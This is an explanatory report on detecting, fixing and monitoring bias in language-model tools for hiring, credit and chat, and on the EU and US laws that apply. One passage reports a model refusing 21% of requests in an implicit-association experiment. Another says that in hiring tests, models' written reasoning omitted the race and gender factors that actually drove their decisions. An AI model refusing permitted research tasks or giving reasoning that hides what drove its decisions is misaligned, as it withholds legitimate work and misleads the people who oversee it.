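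Free-text answers take longer to check if people have to read them. Reading 4,700 pairs of answers at two minutes per answer would take 313 hours. Measuring real outcomes takes even longer. An employer with 500 applicants a day, half from each group, would need about six days to detect a 5-point gap and more than five months to detect a 1-point gap.

An operator facing a serious bias can't wait for months. It can release a stopgap that has passed the small test, as long as the stopgap is easy to reverse, and run the larger tests while the stopgap is in use. The small test can show that a 10-point gap has mostly gone, but not that the tool now treats everyone equally.

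### Staged release and rollback triggers

Releasing a fix to 1% of users first limits the damage from crude faults and reveals them quickly. For a chatbot that gives a million responses a day, 1% is 10,000. Detecting a rise in refusals from 2% to 4% takes about 1,140 responses from each version, which the small release would supply in under three hours. But 1% of a screening tool's traffic will rarely include enough applicants to reveal a small outcome gap, so this stage can't replace the counterfactual tests. User ratings can't replace them either, because users may like a flawed update, as the small group that tried OpenAI's sycophantic update in April 2025 did.

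Monitoring has to continue after the full release because the model, the prompt and the documents it retrieves can all change, possibly without the deployer knowing. Bolzoni and Capraro (2026), in *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous*, note that users of Microsoft Copilot were told only that its model belonged to the GPT-5 family. They recommend ongoing audits of models from several developers instead of a one-time assessment.

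A rollback trigger has to allow for chance. Suppose the operator sends 500 new counterfactual pairs through the live system each day, and 6% of them change outcome. The measured gap then has a standard error of about 1.1 points. A trigger at 2 points would roll back a fair system about one day in fifteen. A trigger at 4 points would do so about once in ten years, and would still usually catch a sudden 5-point gap on the first day.

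A 3-point gap could persist under that rule, so the operator needs a second trigger on the seven-day average. The standard error of this average is only 0.4 points, so a trigger at 2 points would almost never go off by chance and would catch a lasting 3-point gap within about a week.

If the previous version has the original bias, an automatic rollback replaces the new fault with the old one. Until the operator has another acceptable version to restore, the rollback trigger should instead switch the feature off or send its decisions to a person.

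### When two fairness measures disagree

A fix can pass all these checks on one measure of fairness and fail them on another. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and 60 of the men but only 40 of the women have the required experience. A screening tool accepts 80% of qualified and 10% of unqualified applicants, whatever their gender.

| | Men | Women | Women after equalising acceptance |
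|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants accepted | 48 of 60 (80%) | 32 of 40 (80%) | 40 of 40 (100%) |
| Unqualified applicants accepted | 4 of 40 (10%) | 6 of 60 (10%) | 12 of 60 (20%) |
| Total accepted | 52 | 38 | 52 |
| Share of those accepted who are qualified | 92% | 84% | 77% |

The original tool treats equally qualified men and women alike, and may well show no gap on counterfactual pairs, but its overall acceptance rates for men and women differ by 14 points. An employer could equalize those rates by lowering the cut-off for women. Qualified women would then have a 100% chance of being accepted, and qualified men 80%. The fix would pass a test of equal acceptance rates but fail a test of equal treatment of qualified applicants.

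The original tool doesn't satisfy every measure either, since 92% of the men it accepts are qualified but only 84% of the women. Tuning can't avoid all such conflicts. In 2017, Jon Kleinberg and two colleagues proved that several reasonable measures are compatible only if the groups have the same share of qualified people or the predictions are perfect.

The operator can't use statistics to decide which measure to prefer. If women have less experience because employers used to turn them away, treating equally qualified applicants alike preserves the effect of past discrimination. If the employer hires only on experience that the job needs, accepting men and women at equal rates means holding them to different standards. The operator has to choose and justify a measure before testing, because otherwise it can report whichever one the fix passes.

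### Spillover

Checking other groups is necessary because correcting one bias can change another. Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025) report the broadest experiment on such spillover in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* They applied four techniques to ten open models from seven families, aiming each technique in turn at bias about gender, race, religion or profession. They measured all four kinds of bias after each of the 160 interventions, which gave 160 results for the targeted bias and 480 for the others.

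Two of the techniques, "logit steering" and "activation patching", edit activations. The researchers found a bias direction from contrasting phrases such as "He is" and "She is", then set every activation's component along it to zero. Logit steering does this in the second-to-last layer, and activation patching does it in the last five. The third technique is a prompt that asks for answers without the targeted stereotypes and gives neutral examples. The fourth is BiasEdit, which changes a few weights.

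The test used StereoSet, in which each item has a context and three possible continuations. After "My neighbor is Hispanic", the stereotyped continuation describes someone who doesn't speak English, the anti-stereotyped one describes a teacher who went to college, and the unrelated one is about dogs' tails. Chand and colleagues calculated three scores from the probabilities the model gave to these sentences:

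- The language modelling score (LMS) is the percentage of items in which the stereotyped or the anti-stereotyped continuation is more likely than the unrelated one. It measures coherence, and 100 is best.
- The stereotype score (SS) is the percentage in which the stereotyped continuation is more likely than the anti-stereotyped one. The ideal is 50.
- The combined score (ICAT) is LMS × min(SS, 100 − SS) / 50. A coherent model with no preference scores 100.

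A model with a language modeling score (LMS) of 90 and a stereotype score (SS) of 60 has a combined score of 90 × 40 / 50 = 72. If a fix lowers the SS to 50 but also lowers the LMS to 70, the combined score falls to 70, even though the model no longer prefers stereotypes.

The combined score for the targeted bias improved significantly in only 20.6% of the interventions. The score for other biases worsened significantly in 31.5% of the evaluations. Interventions against racial bias, for example, lowered the score for race by an average of 1.70 points and the score for profession by 3.20.

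Chand and colleagues attribute the spillover to how models learn. Text about religion often also concerns ethnic identity, gender roles and particular occupations, so a model may represent these subjects with overlapping activations, in which case removing one disturbs the others.

They also counted how often each technique lowered the stereotype score for the bias it targeted.

| Technique | Interventions that lowered the targeted stereotype score |
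|---|---|
| BiasEdit | 72.5% |
| Prompt | 45.0% |
| Activation patching | 42.5% |
| Logit steering | 35.0% |

A technique that changed the score at random would lower it about half the time. With 40 interventions per technique, only BiasEdit did clearly better than that, and it had an advantage because it was trained on StereoSet items. This definition of success is also generous, because it counts any decrease, even one from 45 to 40, which moves the model further from balance. BiasEdit's effects varied most between models, and in one case the LMS for another kind of bias fell by more than 20%.

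A loss of coherence also lowers the combined score, so the 31.5% figure does not mean that other biases grew in that share of the evaluations. Coherence decreased in seven of the ten models, and smaller models generally lost more. The results for religion are unstable because StereoSet has only 78 usable items on it. A single changed preference moves the stereotype score for religion by 1.3 points, compared with 0.1 for race, which has 976 items.

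The models had at most seven billion weights, and seven of the ten had no training in following instructions, so the experiment is weak evidence about prompting a current chatbot. The activation edits were crude. They removed the bias direction completely, an approach that also broke Gemma-3 in Karvonen and Marks's tests, and they applied a direction calculated in the last layer to earlier layers. StereoSet also has well-known faults. Chand and colleagues cite critics who point to spelling and grammatical errors, items that don't describe harmful stereotypes, and reliance on the norms of modern English-speaking societies.

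The study therefore shows that testing only for the targeted bias can miss damage elsewhere, but it doesn't establish how often a good fix harms other groups. Running the other tests takes little effort compared with developing the fix.

### Overcorrection and the dispute over GAMA-Bench

A fix can also overcorrect, as Google's did when Gemini drew the US Founding Fathers as people of colour. A one-sided test, which checks only whether women still do worse than men, would pass a tool that now favours women by 10 points. The limits on the acceptable gap must therefore apply in both directions.

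Developers can take steps during training to avoid reversing a bias when they try to remove it. *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (2025) presents a method that makes a model forget stereotypes but retain anti-stereotyped examples, and reports that this reduced bias without reversing it.

There is disagreement over whether current models in general have been overcorrected. *Harsher on Male?* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a relevant test, GAMA-Bench, with 1,298 scenarios. In each, the narrator describes something wrong they did, such as listening to a partner's private recordings, and asks the model whether it was reasonable. Each scenario has one version told by a man and one told by a woman. Ten models answered, and Gemini 3 Pro rated the wording of their answers.

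In conflicts between partners, the answers put full blame on male narrators about 23 percentage points more often than on female narrators. Answers to men also had about 3.3 more punitive words, a larger share of text correcting the narrator, and less empathy. All ten models showed this pattern, with blame gaps from 7.5 points for Kimi 2.5 to 37.4 for Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro. In public conflicts, such as disputes between colleagues, the average blame gap was only about 6 points.

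Gemini 3 Pro may not be a neutral judge, since it showed the same bias in its own answers. But GPT-5.4 agreed with it on the direction of 97.5% of the gaps. Three people who compared 200 pairs of answers, without knowing the narrator's gender or the purpose of the study, agreed with Gemini 3 Pro 76% to 83% of the time, depending on the measure.

The main disagreement is about what the larger gap means. The newsletter Popular AI (2026), in *AI judges men more harshly. Can you trust its relationship advice?*, points out that every couple in the scenarios is a man and a woman, so switching the narrator's gender also switches the partner's. The models might therefore be harsh on men, protective of women, or both. In the public scenarios only the narrator's gender changed, so the smaller gap there is better evidence of harshness towards men.

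Sharma, Gaikwad and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Show a 'Women-Are-Wonderful' Effect in Blame Attribution*, measured the effect of the narrator's gender separately from that of the other person's. They took 11,270 conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, and used GPT-4o to rewrite each with all four combinations of gender. Four models then judged the narrator. Making the narrator a woman reduced the odds of blame by between 9% and 52%, while making the other person a woman multiplied them by between 2.7 and 9.2. In one case, a man refused to move near his partner's university because of the cost. When the partner was changed from a boyfriend to a girlfriend, three of the four models changed their verdict from not at fault to at fault.

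The odds make the effect look larger than it is in practice. Gender changed 5.2% to 19.1% of verdicts, but some changes favoured women and others favoured men, so the net shift in favour of women was 1.7 to 5.2 percentage points. Changing one person's gender in a couple also changes whether the couple is same-sex, which could explain some of the effect. However, when Sharma and colleagues excluded romantic conflicts, the effect of the other person's gender remained in all four models.

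Much of the gap between partners in GAMA-Bench may therefore reflect protection of women rather than harshness towards men, so a developer who trained a model to judge male and female narrators alike could leave the larger effect in place.

The blame gap was smallest in scenarios involving mild violence, at 19 points, and largest for invasions of privacy, at 26. This is evidence against defending the gap on the ground that violence by men is, on average, more dangerous, because the gap should then be largest in the scenarios involving mild violence.

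None of this proves overcorrection, in which an attempt to remove one bias causes the opposite one. Sharma and colleagues note that people also tend to judge women more favourably, so models may have learned the pattern from human writing. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) found that all the gender biases it detected favoured women and all the racial ones favoured minorities, but treats overcorrection as only a hypothesis. It suggests comparing a model before and after post-training.

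Si and colleagues made this kind of comparison with Qwen3-4B. The table shows how many percentage points more often each version put full blame on men.

| Version of Qwen3-4B | Conflicts between partners | Public conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Before post-training | 7.5 | 9.9 |
| Standard post-trained version | 23.6 | 1.5 |
| Later version for following instructions | 25.6 | 12.9 |
| Later version for reasoning | 38.4 | 6.7 |

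Post-training greatly increased the gap between partners but had no consistent effect in public conflicts. It also taught the models how to give advice, so the increase may not have come from training against bias. Overcorrection in post-training also can't explain the gap that existed beforehand.

Models also differ in their patterns of bias. Bolzoni and Capraro asked ten models to rate, from 1 to 7, whether it would be acceptable to abuse or torture someone to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave an average of 7.00 for abusing a man and 1.48 for abusing a woman, but 7.00 for torturing either. GPT-5.5 rated both acts far more acceptable against a man, while three models gave the same rating in every case. In a separate task, the models guessed who had written a child's sentence, and different models showed opposite gender patterns. A developer that assumes its model has the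 usual bias could create a new one by correcting for it.

### Fair answers from stereotyped processing

All the checks so far examine a model's output. Lee and Lai (2025) asked in *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models* whether a model can reach an acceptable answer through a biased process. According to Lai's Diversity Science Lab, *Nature Machine Intelligence* accepted the paper in July 2026.

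Lee and Lai adapted the Implicit Association Test, in which people sort words by pressing keys. Many people are slower when women share a key with career words than when men do. Instead of timing responses, Lee and Lai counted the tokens that a reasoning model writes before it answers. They told the model to sort men's names under "career" and women's under "family", or the other way round, then gave it one name at a time. In their illustration, the model used 64 tokens to put Steve under "career" and 192 to put him under "family". It gave the required answer both times, so checking only its answers would not reveal the difference.

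Lee and Lai ran ten such tests on five models. OpenAI's o3-mini used 53% more tokens on average when the instruction went against the usual association. DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-8B showed the same pattern in most tests. Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed the reverse in most tests on race and gender. It often identified the psychological test, and it refused 21% of all requests, mostly those that followed a stereotype. Lee and Lai suggest that its safety training caused the difference, but the content of its reasoning did not explain the token counts.

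Extra tokens alone are not evidence of prejudice. The models also used more tokens to pair flowers with unpleasant words and insects with pleasant ones, which suggests that the method detects any unfamiliar association. The human test is also disputed. *New study challenges the core assumption* (Dolan, 2026) describes an analysis of about 109,000 test sessions, which suggests that scores depend more on people's deliberate efforts to avoid mistakes than on automatic prejudice.

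Anyone checking a fix needs to know whether such associations predict unfair decisions. Jia, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models*, found that they did in medical decision tasks, where models with stronger associations made more discriminatory choices. However, *When the Top Answer Decides* (2026) cites several studies in which measures of a model's internal bias did not reliably match its bias in applications.

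A stereotyped pattern of processing is therefore a reason to test more decisions, especially close ones, but not to reject a fix. Written reasoning that shows no sign of bias can't replace testing with the counterfactual pairs. In Karvonen and Marks's hiring tests, the written reasoning never mentioned race or gender, even though both affected the decisions.

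## What does the law require once bias is known?

Neither the European Union nor the United States has a general deadline for repairing a biased language model. Discrimination law applies whether a person or a model makes a decision, so an employer that knows of a bias and keeps using the model risks a new claim with every rejection. Newer AI laws add duties to correct, stop or report a biased system, but many of these had not taken effect by early December 2026.

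### The EU's duties to correct, stop and report

The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties on high-risk systems, which include tools for selecting job applicants and assessing people's credit. A general chatbot with a political slant usually isn't high-risk. The Act distinguishes a system's "provider", which puts it on the market under its own name, from the organisation that uses it. A firm that builds a screening tool on another company's model is therefore a provider, even if it can't change the model's weights.

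*Article 20*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, requires a provider with reason to think that its system breaches the Act to "immediately" correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. The provider must also inform the organisations that use the system. A provider that needs months to retrain its model would have to find a quicker fix that works or switch the system off.

The Act also requires providers to report serious incidents, which include breaches of EU law protecting fundamental rights. The European Commission's *Article 73* gives a provider at most 15 days to report an incident after learning of it, or two days if the infringement is widespread. According to the training company AI CERTs, the Commission's draft guidance counts credit scoring that systematically excludes certain groups as a reportable incident.

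The provider must tell the authorities before it investigates by altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. A provider that wanted to find the cause by ablation, as xAI did with Grok, would be safer doing so on a copy.

In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed many of the high-risk rules.

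| Rule | Start date for hiring and credit tools |
|---|---|
| Permission to use sensitive data to detect and correct bias | 27 July 2026 |
| Provider must correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system | 2 December 2027 |
| Organisation using the system must suspend it and raise the alarm if it poses a risk | 2 December 2027 |
| Provider must report serious incidents | 2 August 2026 formally, but probably 2 December 2027 in practice |

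It is unclear when reporting must begin. The Omnibus did not change the chapter on incidents, but it postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, and until those rules apply it is hard to say who has to report. The final guidance was also still unavailable in the summer of 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models already have a separate duty to report serious incidents.

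The Omnibus also exempts high-risk systems that are already on the market when the rules take effect, until their design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed. Retraining a model might count as a significant change and make the whole Act apply to that system, while adding a line to the prompt probably would not. A provider could therefore choose to edit the prompt even when retraining would correct the bias more thoroughly.

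For now, an employer in the EU with a biased hiring tool must act because of ordinary equality law, which has prohibited discrimination in recruitment for decades and has no grace period for AI. Switching the tool off is the safest first step under either set of rules.

### Sensitive data for finding and checking a bias

An employer may need to know applicants' ethnicity, religion, health or sexual orientation to find out whether an outcome gap has closed. EU data protection law prohibits organisations from processing such data, with limited exceptions. Gender and age are also personal data, but this prohibition doesn't cover them.

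The Omnibus added an exception for detecting and correcting bias, which covers providers and users of any AI system or model. The processing must be "strictly necessary". The Commission had proposed only that it be necessary, and Parliament and the Council raised the standard, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The exception doesn't oblige anyone to look for bias beyond the existing duties on providers of high-risk systems.

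Several conditions affect how an organisation can test a fix:

- It may use sensitive data only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective. Invented counterfactual pairs are synthetic, so an employer has to try them first. They may not reveal a gap that comes from differences between real applicants' documents, such as dialect.
- Other parties may not receive or access the data. An employer therefore can't send its applicants' ethnic origins to the model's developer and ask for a repair. It can send invented examples that reproduce the fault.
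- The organisation must delete the data once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if the retention period ends. If the bias returns with a new model version, it may have to collect the data again.

These conditions favour fixes that an organisation can test with invented cases. The organisation should keep those cases and the overall results, because it can't keep the sensitive records for the next test.

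### US law on automated hiring and lending

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits US employers from discriminating by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, and other federal laws cover age and disability. Disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of their group, such as rejecting a résumé that would have passed under another name. Disparate impact means using a requirement that looks neutral but disproportionately excludes one group and isn't necessary for the job.

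An acceptance rate below 80% of the most successful group's rate is a common warning sign of disparate impact. If a tool accepts 52% of men and 38% of women, the ratio is 38 / 52, or 73%. The same gap in percentage points produces a lower ratio when the employer is more selective. A 2-point gap gives a ratio of 96% if the rates are 52% and 50%, but 78% if they are 9% and 7%. An employer that interviews a small share of applicants can therefore have a legal problem even when the gap looks small.

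In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. The order did not change Title VII, and job applicants can still sue. Under a rule that took effect in July 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau no longer recognises disparate impact under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Lenders still may not treat applicants differently by group, and mortgage lenders can face disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act. A lender that refuses credit must also give specific reasons, so the answer "Other", which Qwen2.5 often gave in the mortgage experiment, would not be enough.

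*Mobley v. Workday* may decide how far suppliers of hiring software share liability with employers. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday in 2023 after employers using its software repeatedly rejected him. In 2024, Judge Rita Lin let the case proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. In 2026, she again refused to dismiss discrimination claims (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*).

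More than 15,000 people have joined the age part of the case. On 10 November 2026, Workday asked the judge to break up this group and to refuse nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability claims, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). The hearing is on 9 March 2027. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge" and argues that each customer switches on and configures the features.

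Workday also points out that applicants described the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and at nearly 500 that had not. But those accounts don't show whether rejection was equally common in the two sets of employers. The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data Workday supplied did not include it. Without data on which groups applicants belong to, neither side can easily establish whether the software affected those groups unequally.

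State and city rules add further duties:

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since 2023, requires employers that use an automated hiring tool to have had it independently audited for bias within the past year and to publish a summary of the results. The audit compares acceptance rates by sex and by race or ethnicity. The law doesn't require the employer to correct any gap the audit finds. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day, but enforcement has been weak. In December 2025, the state comptroller's auditors reported 17 possible violations among 32 companies, where the city's own review of the same companies had found one.

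Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act before it took effect. The new version starts on 1 January 2027 and relies more on notices, explanations and human review than on the original's broad duty to prevent discrimination.

Mills reports that since 1 October 2026, Connecticut employers have not been able to use the involvement of AI as a defence against a discrimination claim.

None of these laws gives an employer a grace period to keep using a tool it knows is discriminatory. Applicants can also challenge past decisions, and they generally have 180 or 300 days to file a federal complaint, depending on the state. An employer that finds a bias should therefore preserve its records and review recent rejections while it repairs the tool.

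### Why a correction can itself be unlawful

Setting a lower cut-off for women can close an outcome gap, but Title VII prohibits employers from adjusting scores or using different cut-offs on employment tests based on race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. A model's rating of a résumé may not count as a "test", but the general ban on disparate treatment would probably still apply. Instructing a model to favour women has the same problem.

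A correction can be legally risky even when it applies to everyone. The city of New Haven discarded the results of a fire service promotion exam because White candidates had done much better than Black candidates. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled that this was disparate treatment. An employer that discards results for this reason needs strong evidence that keeping them would make it liable for disparate impact, and fear of a lawsuit is not enough. The Court still allowed employers to consider how to make a test fair to all groups before giving it.

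An employer is therefore in a stronger legal position if it corrects a tool before scoring new applicants than if it changes the results after seeing who passed. The risk of changing results afterwards makes it harder to compensate people whom a biased tool has already rejected. Reassessing every affected application with the corrected tool is easier to defend than accepting extra members of one group, although under *Ricci* the employer should first document why the original results were unlawful.

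EU law leaves slightly more room for preferences. The Court of Justice has allowed employers to favour the under-represented sex when candidates are equally qualified, if they still consider each person individually. In *Abrahamsson* (2000), it rejected a Swedish rule that could put a less qualified candidate ahead of a better qualified one. That ruling would make it difficult to justify adding a fixed bonus to all women's scores.

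The law therefore encourages corrections that apply the same procedure to everyone. An employer can hide names, drop a requirement that the job doesn't need, or average the scores a résumé gets under a man's and a woman's name. Affine editing also treats all applicants alike. But courts developed these principles for exams and human decisions, so it is still uncertain how they apply to a model's activations.

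### Political slant in models that the US government buys

No general US law requires a chatbot to be politically neutral, but the federal government restricts which models its own agencies can buy. On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that lets agencies buy only language models developed according to two principles. Models must be truthful and acknowledge uncertainty, and they must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that don't favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). The order cites Gemini's inaccurate pictures of the Founding Fathers.

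The order allows a developer to build a judgement into a model if the user requests it or can easily find out about it. A supplier can comply by disclosing its system prompt, specifications or test results. The White House budget office issued the procurement guidance on 11 December 2025 and gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their procedures. Agencies must ask suppliers for basic documentation and a way for users to report answers that breach the principles.

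If a supplier breaks these contract terms, the agency must give it a reasonable period to correct the model. After that, the agency can end the contract and charge the supplier the cost of taking the model out of service. Neither document sets a single deadline for all repairs, so the contract determines how soon the supplier must act. A prompt edit may be enough if it works in the agency's own use. Publishing the new wording helps the supplier show that it has hidden nothing.

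### The FTC's proposal and the dispute over neutrality

On 1 July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, proposed extending similar ideas to the whole market. The FTC argues in a draft policy statement that people expect AI systems to aim for accurate answers, so a company that secretly steers its system towards ideological goals may be deceiving its customers. PYMNTS's *FTC Seeks Comments On Alleged Political Bias in AI Chatbots* (2026) quotes the example of a developer that distorts factual answers to correct "historical injustices".

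The proposal could also affect attempts to reduce discrimination. *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law* (Rozen and Godoy, 2026) reports the FTC's position that companies may break the law by training chatbots to avoid discriminating against particular groups. The FTC adds that complying with a state law such as Colorado's does not excuse deception. Developers could then face action from one authority for leaving a bias in place and from another for removing it.

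The FTC accepted public comments on its proposed statement until 31 July and does not appear to have issued a final version by early December 2026. Even a final version would only explain how the FTC intends to apply existing law, and the agency would still have to prove deception in each case.

Supporters of the two measures argue that users can't detect hidden steering and that a false answer is harmful whatever its motive. They add that the government, like any customer, can choose what it buys. Critics accept much of this but object to officials deciding what is true or neutral. The only ideology the executive order names as an example is one the administration opposes. The digital rights group EFF argues that the government "may not install itself as the arbiter of truth" (Noble and Tsukayama, 2026, *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*).

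In Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026), Keith Fentonmiller adds that the FTC has not identified a single deceived consumer. Fentonmiller also cites Supreme Court rulings that protect video games and social media companies' editorial choices as free speech. This objection is stronger against the FTC than against the procurement rules, because a developer can decline a government contract but can't opt out of consumer law.

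The standard of accuracy also settles fewer cases than its supporters suggest. It rules out a false picture of the Founding Fathers, but not all biased advice. When a woman asks what salary to request, a lower figure might accurately predict what employers will offer her and still be biased advice. Nor does accuracy determine how much space a summary should give each side of a debate. OpenAI and Anthropic measure political slant by their own definitions, and a regulator would need a definition too.

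The proposal sets no deadline and doesn't clearly rule out any fix. In practice, it mainly makes undisclosed corrections riskier. A developer that publishes its instructions and explains what its training rewards has a better defence under both the proposal and the procurement rules. Correcting only the faulty behaviour also carries less risk than broad steering that might alter factual answers.

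### When the deployer finds the bias but only the developer can retrain

Suppose an employer finds that its screening tool rejects too many older applicants. It bought the tool from a software company, which uses another company's model through an API. The employer can stop using the tool at once, the software company can change the prompt or hide dates of birth, and only the model's developer can change the weights.

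The employer is still responsible to the applicants because it made the hiring decisions, and it can't postpone its duties until the developer releases a better model. *Mobley* may make the software company liable as well. A claim against the model's developer would usually be harder, since the developer may not know how its customers use the model. Colorado's new law could make such claims easier. According to the FTC's account in PYMNTS, the law explicitly allows claims against AI companies for discrimination that their customers cause by using the products.

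From December 2027, EU law will divide duties more clearly between the organisations that use high-risk systems and the providers. If a system poses a risk, the organisation using it must suspend it and inform the provider and the authorities. Agent Liability EU notes that the organisation should not wait until it has established the cause. The provider must then correct or disable the system. The provider must also have a written agreement with the suppliers of its components, including the model, covering the information, technical access and assistance it needs. The Omnibus added fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaching the duty to have this agreement.

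Under the same rules, an organisation that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider and takes over the provider's duties. An employer could become the provider by fine-tuning a screening model to remove a bias, but not by turning the tool off or adding human review. The employer should ask the original provider for a fix before doing any retraining of its own.

A contract can settle what the law leaves open. It can give the developer two working days to acknowledge a report of bias, for example, and a month to offer a correction or explain why it can't. It can require the developer to give notice before changing a model and to keep the old version available while the deployer tests the new one. The deployer also needs the right to run bias tests, keep the results and suspend payments while the tool is off. The federal procurement terms are a useful model for ending the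 contract, because they give the supplier time to fix the problem and let the buyer leave at the supplier's expense.

Small deployers often can't negotiate such clauses and have to accept a developer's standard terms. An indemnity, one company's promise to pay another's losses, can reimburse an employer after a lawsuit, but it doesn't remove the employer's liability to the applicants or repair the model. A deployer that can't obtain a promise of timely help needs a replacement model or a manual procedure ready before it puts the tool into service.
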